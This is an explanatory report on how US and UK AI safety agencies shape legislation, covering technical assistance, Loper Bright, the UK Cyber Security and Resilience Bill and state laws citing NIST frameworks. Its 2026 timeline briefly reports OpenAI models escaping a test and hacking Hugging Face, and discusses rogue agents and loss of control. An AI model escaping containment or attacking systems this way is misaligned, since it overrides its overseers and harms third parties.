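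Agencies can influence a bill once more after both chambers have passed it. OMB asks the agencies concerned whether the President should sign or veto the bill, and the department must recommend one or the other in a confidential letter. Although the agency can no longer change the text at this stage, it can help to stop the bill by recommending a veto.

### Advice after Loper Bright

In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that doctrine, courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, even if the judges would have read it differently. Judges must now find the single best meaning themselves, although they can still give weight to an agency's expertise.

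This should make drafting advice more valuable, because an agency can no longer count on resolving unclear wording later. Former congresswoman Schwartz (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs*, told senators that the Court considered current laws not specific enough. She was presenting a report by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, which cites research showing that congressional and agency staff typically took Chevron into account when they worked on bills. According to the report, Congress is also short of people to write clearer bills. House committee staff numbers have fallen steeply since 1990, and professional drafting offices have not kept up with demand.

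The ruling may also change what agencies ask for. Before it, Walker worried that agencies were helping to write vague statutes and then benefiting when courts deferred to their interpretations. He suggested that courts should defer less, so that agencies could keep advising in private but would have less reason to serve themselves. If he was right, regulators should now be keener on precise wording than his interviewees were in 2015.

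*Loper Bright* affects NIST and CAISI mostly indirectly. Their guidance is voluntary, so they seldom interpret a statute in a way that a company could challenge in court. Their advice is more likely to become more useful on bills that give power to regulators. If Congress told a regulator to control "high-risk AI systems" without defining the term, a judge might now decide what it meant. NIST's experts could help write a definition that testers can apply. Congress can also state in the law that an agency will define the term, which *Loper Bright* still allows.

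Congress may not want precise definitions, however. The former senators Heidi Heitkamp and Mel Martinez, who chaired the group behind the Bipartisan Policy Center's report, wrote that vague language often makes it easier for the parties to agree. Congress could also hire its own experts instead of relying on agencies, as the report recommends. It is plausible that *Loper Bright* has increased demand for agencies' advice, but there is little direct evidence for this so far. Patarino and colleagues' study does not mention the ruling, though it was published two years later.

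### How advice fails

The Niskanen Center's *Checklist for Technical Assistance* tells aides to say what kind of feedback they want, which parts of the bill they will not change, and when they need an answer. The table combines the problems this advice implies with those that ACUS and Walker's interviewees described. The signs listed are inferences about what an aide or an observer would notice.

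| How the advice fails | Signs |
|---|---|
| It arrives too late | The committee has already agreed its amendments, and the aide will not reopen the text |
| The request was unclear | The comments concentrate on a part of the bill that the sponsor will not change |
| The right experts never saw the draft | The reply corrects cross-references but ignores whether anyone can measure what the bill requires |
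| Offices within the agency disagree | The reply is vague, or two officials give different answers |
| The agency is protecting its own discretion | Most of the suggested edits turn duties into options |
| Officials present a political objection as a technical one | The reply opposes the bill's aim without naming a legal conflict, a missing resource or a practical obstacle |
| Precise wording costs votes | The agency's definition appears in one version, and a vaguer phrase replaces it in the next |
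| The aide leaves | A new aide asks the same questions, or the next draft duplicates existing law |

Late advice is probably the easiest failure to prevent. One official in Shobe's study said that after a committee has amended a bill, "no one wants us to be bringing up issues". An aide can avoid this by talking to the agency before writing any text. Staff turnover is harder to fix. Aides in members' offices stay for only three years on average.

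Political objections are the hardest to detect, because an official who opposes a bill can usually find a real technical flaw in it. Some agencies separate their comments by type. Patarino and colleagues describe one that marks legal suggestions in purple and policy suggestions in red. Aides can also ask the same question of the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, or of former agency staff, who no longer have to represent the agency's view.

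### The record on AI bills

There is very little public evidence of NIST or CAISI commenting on a particular AI bill. FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill* reports that when Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to make federal agencies use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, NIST said that it does not comment on pending legislation. An agency would give this answer whether or not it had privately sent suggestions to the bill's sponsor.

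The clearest admission that NIST takes part in drafting bills concerns internet-connected devices, not AI. Inside Cybersecurity's *NIST consults with congressional offices on emerging IoT procurement legislation* reports that a senior NIST official, Charles Romine, confirmed the agency was looking at bills on the security of such devices bought by the government. He said NIST understood the motivation behind the bills and declined to say more. In 2020 Congress passed a law of this kind, which required NIST to write the security standards. Romine's remark shows that NIST had access to the people writing such bills, but not what it told them or whether they changed anything as a result.

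CAISI has probably given advice on AI bills. Walker's interviewees said that their agencies helped with nearly all the enacted laws that directly affected those agencies, and Lofgren and Eshoo wrote in 2024 that their staff regularly talked to experts at the Department of Commerce. The Great American AI Act is a likely candidate, since it would write CAISI into law and its sponsors published a draft to get comments from experts before introducing it. But neither NIST nor CAISI is known to have commented on it publicly.

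OMB might have records of any drafting help that CAISI gave, because Circular A-19 requires agencies to send OMB a copy of any written drafting request and of each bill they prepare in response. But agencies have often ignored that requirement, so CAISI may have helped even if OMB has no record of it.

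## Advising ministers on a bill in the United Kingdom

UK AISI's staff advise ministers, so a British backbencher can't send them a draft bill and ask for comments, as a congressional aide can with NIST. Most Acts of Parliament also start as government bills, so the institute has its best chance of changing a law while ministers and officials are preparing the bill. Outsiders seldom see this advice, partly because the Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for information about making government policy.

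### From advice to an Act

Departments follow the Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* when they prepare a bill. Suppose the minister for AI wants companies to report serious incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

The minister's policy officials first write a submission, a short paper that describes the options and recommends one. UK AISI's experts can contribute to it, and their advice is easy to accept at this point because the minister has not yet defended a position in public. They might warn that companies can detect only some kinds of incident. They might also argue that voluntary guidance would be enough, and if the minister agrees, there may be no bill.

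If the minister wants to go ahead, the department needs collective agreement, the consent of ministers in other departments. The minister usually writes to the members of a Cabinet committee, who reply by letter. The Treasury may object to the cost, and the business department may object to the burden on companies. Different officials advise each minister, so UK AISI may need allies in several departments. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The committee will probably become the main place where ministers settle such disagreements.

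The bill also needs time in Parliament. Departments bid for a place in the next session's legislative programme, and a Cabinet committee on parliamentary business and legislation compares the bids by considering how urgent each bill is, whether the policy is ready, and whether the department could achieve its aim without a new Act. UK AISI can help with all three questions, but it can't make a bill a political priority. The Cabinet agrees the programme, and the government announces it in the King's Speech at the start of the session. A department that fails to get a place can try to add its clause to another bill.

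Next, policy officials write down what each clause should achieve. The department's lawyers turn this into instructions for the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, the specialist government lawyers who write the text. Counsel reply with drafts and questions, such as who must report an incident if one company owns the agent and another runs it. The department's lawyers pass the questions to the policy officials, who may ask UK AISI, so the institute's experts rarely deal directly with the person writing the clause. They can protect their advice by asking to see each draft and checking whether a tester could apply its definitions.

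Before a bill is introduced, the committee on legislation checks that it is ready. The department also prepares explanatory notes, an estimate of costs and benefits, and a memorandum justifying any powers the bill gives to ministers. UK AISI can supply evidence for these papers. Sometimes the government publishes a draft bill first, which outsiders can compare with the final version.

Once the bill is in Parliament, officials called the bill team brief the minister on each amendment and recommend whether to accept it. The minister can also propose government amendments, which other ministers must agree to and parliamentary counsel must draft. These amendments give UK AISI another chance to influence the bill, especially in the House of Lords, where no party has a majority and ministers more often have to compromise.

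When the institute's experts give evidence to a parliamentary committee, Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules limits what they may say. They can explain a test result to MPs, but they speak for their ministers, so they should not reveal that a minister rejected their advice on a clause.

Members of Parliament can learn what UK AISI thinks from its publications. Two speakers in the Lords have quoted the same sentence from a report it published in December 2025, about a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI. One did so on 29 January 2026, according to Westminster Brief. A minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied to the other that the institute's research was "advice the Government listen to" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*). The campaign group PauseAI UK (2026), which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, also cited the institute's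 *Frontier AI Trends Report* in written evidence to MPs examining a cyber security bill.

After royal assent, the department's lawyers usually write the regulations, often after consulting industry. In the example, regulations might specify which incidents companies must report and how quickly. If UK AISI lost an argument about the bill, the institute may be able to raise it again at this stage if the Act left the question open.

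### How much discretion officials have

Most of the officials who do this work are middle-ranking civil servants. For *The Civil Servant as Legislator* (2003), the political scientist Edward Page interviewed members of the bill teams behind four Acts that received royal assent in 2002. Besides carrying out ministers' instructions, the officials had helped start policies and get them onto the political agenda, worked out the details, and managed the bills' passage through Parliament. Officials could also help get a policy into a party's election manifesto.

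*Policy Bureaucracy* (Page and Jenkins, 2005) drew on interviews with more than a hundred middle-ranking officials. Ministers often gave them only a broad aim, which left them considerable discretion over how to achieve it. The officials tried to work out from speeches and earlier decisions what the minister would want, and rarely treated their discretion as freedom to follow their own preferences. They asked for guidance when a choice looked politically sensitive. Page and Jenkins called this "invited authority" because officials invited their superiors to use their power.

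Page and Jenkins also found that these officials moved between jobs often and learned about each subject as they went. Their main expertise was in how government works. Such an official would need help defining "AI agent", and UK AISI could provide it. The official and the institute might settle the definition without the minister ever considering it as a separate question, so the minister's diary would not show the institute's influence.

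The studies are a limited guide to AI law. The interviewees were describing their own work, none of which concerned AI. The 2003 article covers only bills that passed, so it can't show how often officials prepared bills that ministers then dropped. Officials probably also have less discretion over AI in late 2026 than they would over a less prominent subject, because the Prime Minister has become personally involved.

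### The frontier AI bill

UK AISI's first opportunity to shape a law written specifically for advanced AI was a bill that the government had still not published by autumn 2026. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), an opinion article whose author had proposed a separate AI regulation bill, the government was supposed to have a draft ready at the end of 2024, and then to hold a consultation announced in autumn 2025. By March 2026 it had published neither.

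The reported reasons for delaying the bill changed over time. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant a further delay. Ministers then put more weight on existing law. In February 2026, in response to a question about cyber threats from AI, Baroness Lloyd said that data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules already applied to AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2026 she began her reply to a Lords debate on AI regulation with AI's benefits for science, public services and economic growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

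The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made the most developed argument on 6 December 2026. He told the BBC that no one country could solve the problem by passing a law, because the leading models come from the United States and, after a delay, from China. Asked about forcing developers to allow independent tests, which the head of MI6 had called for the day before, Reynolds replied that Britain could lose access to the models if it made this a legal requirement, as reported in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, was among the MPs calling for new AI safety laws.

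This argument matters a lot to UK AISI, because it relies on developers' goodwill to test models before release. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reported that the government had worked with the companies and the US government "to retain access" for the institute, so ministers evidently did not take that access for granted. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, added that the institute's scientists were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A law requiring pre-release tests would give the institute a firmer right to test models, but developers could respond by releasing them later in Britain, or not at all.

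There is some evidence on how large that risk is. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith, who is worried about new regulation, presents this as a sign that regulation already slows access. But Britain reached 7% without a law specific to frontier AI, and the EU, which has one, was only four percentage points higher. Compulsory testing might provoke a stronger reaction than either, so the figures don't establish how large the risk is.

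It is not publicly known whether UK AISI advised ministers for or against the bill. The reasons ministers gave in public were mostly about trade, diplomacy and the law, on which the institute has no special expertise. An agency may have less influence on whether ministers legislate than on how they do.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, from the same King's Speech, did reach Parliament. It updates the 2018 rules on the security of essential services. It brings data centres and managed IT providers under those rules and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its plans in April 2025 in its *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement* (2025). The National Cyber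 Security Centre's director of national resilience welcomed them the same day, according to the NCSC. British technical agencies typically appear in public this way, supporting proposals that ministers have already announced. Any disagreements would have come earlier and in private.

The dates up to September in the table come mostly from UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025).

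| Date | Event | Relevance to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | The government introduces the bill in the Commons | It has no separate regime for AI |
| 5 February 2026 | Commons committee stage | The government opposes amendments on AI incidents |
| 16 June 2026 | The bill completes its Commons stages | It goes to the Lords without an AI clause |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face | Ministers and peers have a real example of an AI agent causing an incident |
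| 1 and 3 September 2026 | Lords committee stage | Peers propose several amendments on AI |
| 12 October 2026 | Narayan's written statement | The government is "considering" changes on AI |
| 19 October 2026 | The government tables its amendment | The bill gains a proposed clause on AI incidents |
| Late November 2026 | MPs debate the bill after its Lords stages | The AI clause is now in the bill |

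In February, the government argued against the amendments on the grounds that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming AI would give too much priority to one source of risk. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, the minister added that the government was already working on AI risks, "not least in the AI Security Institute". The government was now using UK AISI's existence as a reason not to legislate. An agency that seems to be handling a problem can reduce the demand for a law, even if its own research describes the problem as serious.

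Government MPs could also defeat amendments they opposed. In June the Commons voted 255 to 77 against a proposed clause on the risks of relying on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

The Lords gave critics more room. According to the list UK Parliament published on 21 August, Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included chatbots and large language models. Other amendments would have given UK AISI its own powers, and a further set would have let a minister order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre as a last resort. Mondaq (2026) reports that the government rejected the shutdown power and told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off".

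By then the government had abolished DSIT, in July, and the bill had moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which proposed 64 government amendments, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. UK AISI had moved to the Cabinet Office, so it was no longer in the same department as the team responsible for the bill.

Narayan's statement of 12 October described what the government might add to the bill, including ways to identify and report near misses, reduce AI risks that spread across organisations, and learn from AI incidents. Narayan promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. Nuala Polo, UK policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation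 on AI developers".

The government tabled a clause one week later. Officials had almost certainly started work on it before the statement, because a government amendment needs other ministers' agreement and has to be drafted by parliamentary counsel. Anyone who waited for the promised discussions was probably too late to change the clause much, although they could still influence the regulations. UK AISI's best chance to advise on the clause was probably between the Hugging Face incident in July and early October.

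Published descriptions of the clause differ on its scope. Smith, writing in UnHerd before the Lords debated it, thought it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused. The bill could cover a developer as a "critical supplier", for example if an energy company used its model. Miller's *Cyber security*, written after the Commons debate, described a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

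Smith opposes the clause and Miller's company sells protection against badly behaved agents, so both writers have an interest in the subject. Their accounts may also be compatible, because a power to investigate an incident could include a power to test the model involved. Miller's account is closer to the government's stated purpose, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* summarises as understanding how AI incidents happen and preventing them from recurring.

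The government left much of the detail to secondary legislation, which will follow a consultation with industry. The regulations will probably have to settle which incidents count and what a company must hand over. According to Miller, reporting of near misses, which Narayan had raised in October, would be voluntary at most under the bill. In the Commons debate, Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her. Parliament publishes such letters, so the reply may show what evidence the government had. UK AISI's testers would be well placed to supply an example.

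On 1 December ITPro was still describing the bill as "upcoming", so it had probably not yet received royal assent.

UK AISI's part in the clause is hard to establish. The institute was publishing research on uncontrolled AI behaviour long before October, so it could have influenced the clause, but ministers already had that research in February, when they rejected similar proposals. The phrase "loss of control" appears both in the institute's reports and in the debate around the clause, but it is too widely used to be strong evidence of influence. The institute clearly had access, because Narayan's statement describes it working with the National Cyber Security Centre and DCMS on plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, but the statement does not mention it advising on the clause.

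The Hugging Face incident is a more likely cause of the government's change of mind. Miller writes that it is widely seen as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill. Peers were also pressing for stronger measures, and ministers may have preferred to offer a clause of their own. UK AISI could still have influenced the clause's wording, for instance by explaining why an incident at an energy company might originate in the developer's model. Drafts, or the instructions to parliamentary counsel, would show whether it did.

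The regulations may give the institute a clearer role, although it could face competition from a new National Agentic Security Unit. The 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for the unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If the unit investigates these incidents, ministers may turn to it for advice on what companies should report.

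### Alex Sobel's bill on superintelligence

MPs who want a stricter law can propose one themselves, and campaign groups can help them in ways that civil servants can't. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. In January a peer had already thanked the group for help preparing a speech about superintelligence, according to Westminster Brief.

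The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in the UK. It would also require the government to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could help someone build it. Mondaq quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, subvert or get around the authorities.

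ControlAI could write this without asking a minister, satisfying the Treasury or showing that officials could enforce it, and could publish it under its own name. To apply the definition, someone would have to judge whether a model is capable of subverting the authorities before it has tried. For a government bill, UK AISI would probably have been asked whether any test could show this. UK AISI may have advised ministers on how to respond to Sobel's bill, but no such advice is public.

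The Commons was due to consider the bill at second reading on 13 November. Its prospects were poor because the Commons sets aside only a few Fridays for backbench bills, and those from the ballot at the start of the session have priority. Sobel introduced this one a month after the session began, so it was probably well down the list. If the Commons runs out of time before reaching a bill, a single MP can block it by objecting. There is no report that the bill passed its second reading, and Reynolds was still arguing against a domestic AI safety law on 6 December.

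## Writing voluntary guidance that legislatures put into law

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation. Colorado cited the framework in a statute in 2024, and Texas cited a companion document in one in 2025. Under both laws, a company that followed NIST's advice could gain a defence against enforcement by the state's attorney general. NIST is not known to have asked for either clause. Colorado has since repealed its law. The White House has told NIST to revise the framework, and the revision may change what the Texas clause requires.

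### How NIST wrote the framework

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The order is now in the U.S. Code at 15 U.S.C. § 278h–1. It gave NIST's director two years to work on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" and required periodic updates. The framework had to describe ways of assessing AI systems and reducing their risks, set common definitions for properties such as safety, privacy, fairness and bias, and incorporate industry best practices. It could not require anyone to use a particular product.

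NIST developed the framework through several rounds of drafts and public comment. *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) reports that the agency published a request for information in late July 2021, held a workshop in October and released a concept paper in mid-December. NIST took comments on that paper until 25 January 2022 (NIST, 2021). It released a full draft on 17 March, with a second workshop at the end of the month, and promised to incorporate comments received by 29 April into the next version. Later in 2022, NIST asked for comments on a second draft and on part of a draft Playbook, an online companion that suggests practical steps.

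NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, a few weeks after the two years were up. NIST says it had received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations by then. The best chance to change the text that Colorado later cited was in 2021 and 2022, before the state had a bill. The chance to change the companion document that Texas cited came in 2024, when NIST took comments on a draft. Few people outside the AI industry and its critics would have had a reason to comment either time.

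### The framework and its generative AI profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work of managing AI risks into four functions:

- Govern: an organisation sets policies, makes named people responsible and keeps an inventory of its AI systems.
- Map: it works out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm.
- Measure: it tests the system and tracks the risks it has found.
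- Manage: it decides which risks to deal with first, and acts on them.

Each function has categories and subcategories, which NIST wrote as results to achieve. One subcategory under Govern, for example, is that the organisation has procedures for taking AI systems out of service safely. NIST wrote that the list is not a checklist and that organisations may choose the parts that suit their resources. It also declined to set an acceptable level of risk, so two companies could follow the framework and one could release a product that the other would cancel.

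This flexibility made the framework easier for companies to accept, but when a law protects companies for "complying" with it, a court will find it harder to decide who has complied. NIST didn't write the framework with that decision in mind. An agency that expects legislators to cite its guidance could mark a small core of steps that an outsider can verify, such as keeping the inventory, though companies would probably resist more during the comment rounds.

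The companion document began with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told NIST to adapt the framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST drew on a public working group and released a draft on 29 April 2024, according to its *Executive Order Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The final version, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), describes twelve risks, including easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, confident false statements, and harmful bias, followed by about 35 pages of suggested actions. NIST left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems because it wanted to cover only risks already supported by evidence.

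The profile stayed on NIST's website after President Trump revoked the order, and in June 2025 Texas put it into law. NIST is still adding to the series. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a profile for operators of critical infrastructure. A future law on AI in power grids or water systems could cite that profile.

### How voluntary text gains legal force

Voluntary guidance can affect legal disputes before any legislature cites it. In a negligence case, a court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and lawyers on both sides can use a published standard to argue the point. Two law firms that sell compliance advice have forecast legal effects for NIST guidance. When the framework came out, Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) told clients that it offered no formal safe harbour, but that following it could be evidence of good faith. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft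 Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) described a later NIST draft as a potential "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs.

Legislatures and governments can give voluntary text more force in several ways.

The most direct way for a legislature to put voluntary guidance into law is to require people to follow it. Colorado's 2024 act required businesses that used "high-risk" AI systems to run a risk management programme. Whether the programme was reasonable depended partly on the guidance in the "latest version" of NIST's framework, in the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or in an equivalent.

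A safe harbour leaves the company free to ignore the guidance, but the company is protected from liability only if it proves that it met the conditions. A presumption of reasonable care protects the company less, because the state can still win by showing that the company was careless despite following the rules.

A duty to explain requires a company to publish how it has taken standards into account. The company can depart from a standard, but it has to defend the decision in public, and it may be liable if its published account is false.

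Purchasing rules make a standard a condition of selling to the government, so a company can avoid the standard only by giving up that business. NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, already applies to federal contractors this way, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. Representative Lieu tried to do something similar for AI in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which proposed that NIST write standards "including minimum requirements" for AI systems that federal agencies use.

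### State laws in December 2026

| Law | Use of standards | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | A duty and a defence, both tied to NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | Colorado repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | No defence for following a framework | Main duties start on 1 January 2027; a court order delays enforcement |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | A defence tied to "the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
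| California SB 53 (2025) | A duty to explain how the developer uses standards; does not name NIST's framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | A duty to explain, similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Annual independent audits; not known to name NIST's framework | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

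Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's first AI act in 2024 with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it. Legislators could not agree on changes in 2025, and a special session only moved the start date from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). A working group that included lawmakers and the offices of the governor and attorney general then tried to negotiate a compromise. Meanwhile, Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the act in court, and a federal court stayed its enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026).

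Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes a transparency and consumer rights law that applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the defence for companies that followed NIST's framework and fixed their own violations. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) advised companies to keep the testing programmes they had built to earn the defence, but warned that "the statute no longer rewards it". EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticised the loss of the safety and testing requirements. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

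Colorado's new law no longer requires companies to run a risk management programme, which is what NIST's framework helps them do. There is no sign that legislators dropped the framework because they thought it was bad. Legislators may therefore remove an agency's text from a statute because they have dropped the duty it supported, whatever they think of the agency's work.

California's SB 53 depends less on NIST. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". NIST's guidance is an obvious candidate, but a developer could instead rely on an ISO standard or on practices that companies have agreed among themselves. The act also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal document on reporting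 AI incidents if the document's standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the document then counts as meeting the state's reporting duty. The incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 would probably need firmer reporting deadlines to qualify.

New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the amended law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Illinois law is similar but also requires audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes as the first such state requirement. If the law leaves the audit criteria open, auditors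 could take them from a detailed NIST document that the law doesn't name. Bills in Congress to override state AI laws could remove some or all of these provisions.

The Texas and Colorado legislatures both cited NIST's documents by title, so the link between the agency's words and the law is unusually clear. It is harder to tell what the laws would have looked like without those documents. Both laws also accepted other recognised frameworks, and ISO/IEC 42001 already existed when Colorado passed its act, so the two states might well have created the same defences around the ISO standard. NIST probably had more influence on what companies must do to qualify for the defence than on whether the defence existed.

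### What a company must show in Texas

The Texas law bans only a few kinds of intentional harm, such as using AI to discriminate unlawfully, and only the attorney general can enforce it. A company may escape liability if it discovers a violation through testing, or if it discovers one through internal review while "substantially" complying with the most recent version of the NIST profile or another recognised framework (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

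Suppose a letting company uses a chatbot to answer enquiries about flats. An employee instructs it to discourage applicants of one religion. The chatbot turns three people away before the company finds the instruction in an internal review and deletes it. One of the three complains, and the attorney general sends the company a notice.

The company gets 60 days to cure the violation, document the fix and revise its policies. If it succeeds, it pays nothing and does not need the defence. But the attorney general might argue that the harm is incurable because the three applicants have already lost the flats. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* lists penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable violation and $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable one. If a court found three violations, the company would pay between $240,000 and $600,000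 if they were incurable, or between $30,000 and $36,000 if they were curable but it had failed to fix them.

To use the defence, the company would first have to show that its own review found the instruction. A dated report and the chatbot's change log would help. It would also have to show that it was substantially complying with the profile. The evidence might include:

- an inventory listing the chatbot and the person responsible for it
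- a note of what the chatbot was for and whom it could harm
- the results of tests for bias, which is one of the profile's twelve risks
- a record of what the company did about those results, and its reasons for skipping any suggested action that was relevant.

If the court accepted this defence, the company would avoid the whole penalty. It would still have paid for the reviews and paperwork, so the defence is worth most to companies that would do that work anyway.

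Law firms have read the clause differently. Greenberg Traurig lists substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a protection on its own. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* says it protects only a company that also found the violation itself. The quoted text supports the second reading, because the sentence about the frameworks ends with "an internal review process", which makes sense only as a way of discovering violations. On that reading, a company that substantially complied with NIST's framework would get no protection if a journalist discovered the violation first.

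It is also unclear how much difference the clause makes. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*, expected the law to subject many companies to review and few to punishment. A company that is merely careless has not broken the law, so it does not need the defence. *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that much may depend on the attorney general's decisions in individual cases. No court is known to have applied the clause yet.

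### Fixed and moving references

A drafter who cites a standard has to choose between a particular edition and whatever edition is current. Lawyers call a reference to the current edition a dynamic reference, and it often appears in statutes as the words "as amended". Texas used one, as did Colorado in 2024.

When a law cites a fixed edition, legislators can read what they are voting for, and companies know what the law requires until the legislature changes it. But the edition can become outdated. The 2024 profile cited research finding that language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine, and it left out the risks of more advanced systems. A legislature that cited only this edition would keep those judgements in law however much the models improved.

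A moving reference stays up to date without another vote, but it gives whoever updates the document control over part of the law. Courts in some states may treat this as an unconstitutional transfer of legislative power, or may read the reference as covering only the version that existed when the law passed. Federal regulations avoid this problem because a reference to an outside document covers only the approved edition, and the agency has to amend the rule to adopt a later one.

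As a compromise, a law can cite a fixed edition and let an official adopt later ones after public notice, or give companies a year to adjust to a new edition. NIST changes the first number of a version only for major revisions, so a law could also accept versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 automatically and require a new vote for 2.0.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July 2025, about a month after the Texas governor signed HB 149, recommended among other things that NIST revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists the revision among the agency's tasks. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* and the project's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, both note that the framework is being revised.

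The category under Govern on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility is an obvious target for revision. In the profile, the likely targets are the risk of large-scale misinformation campaigns and the environmental impact of running large models. The Action Plan does not mention the profile separately, but NIST built it on the framework's categories and would probably revise it too.

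If NIST deleted the misinformation risk from the profile, a company could qualify for the Texas defence without showing that it had done anything about misinformation, because the defence depends on the most recent version. The President would have changed what a Texas statute requires without any Texas legislator voting on the change. A later president could use the same power to add risks and make the defence harder to qualify for.

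This power has limits. The Texas bans would stay the same, and a company could still rely on another recognised framework. Congress wrote "fairness" and "bias" into the 2020 act as properties that NIST must define, so the agency could not lawfully drop them on the President's instruction alone. The act does not list misinformation, diversity or climate change. An agency that wants to protect part of its guidance from a future president should therefore try to get the subject named in the statute that orders the guidance.

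Even a change of title could cause trouble, because the Texas clause cites the profile by its full name. After the September 2026 order on terminology, NIST renamed its AI page "Super intelligence" but still listed the framework under its old title. If NIST renames the profile, a court would probably treat the new document as the latest version of the old one, but drafters can remove the doubt by adding "or any successor document".

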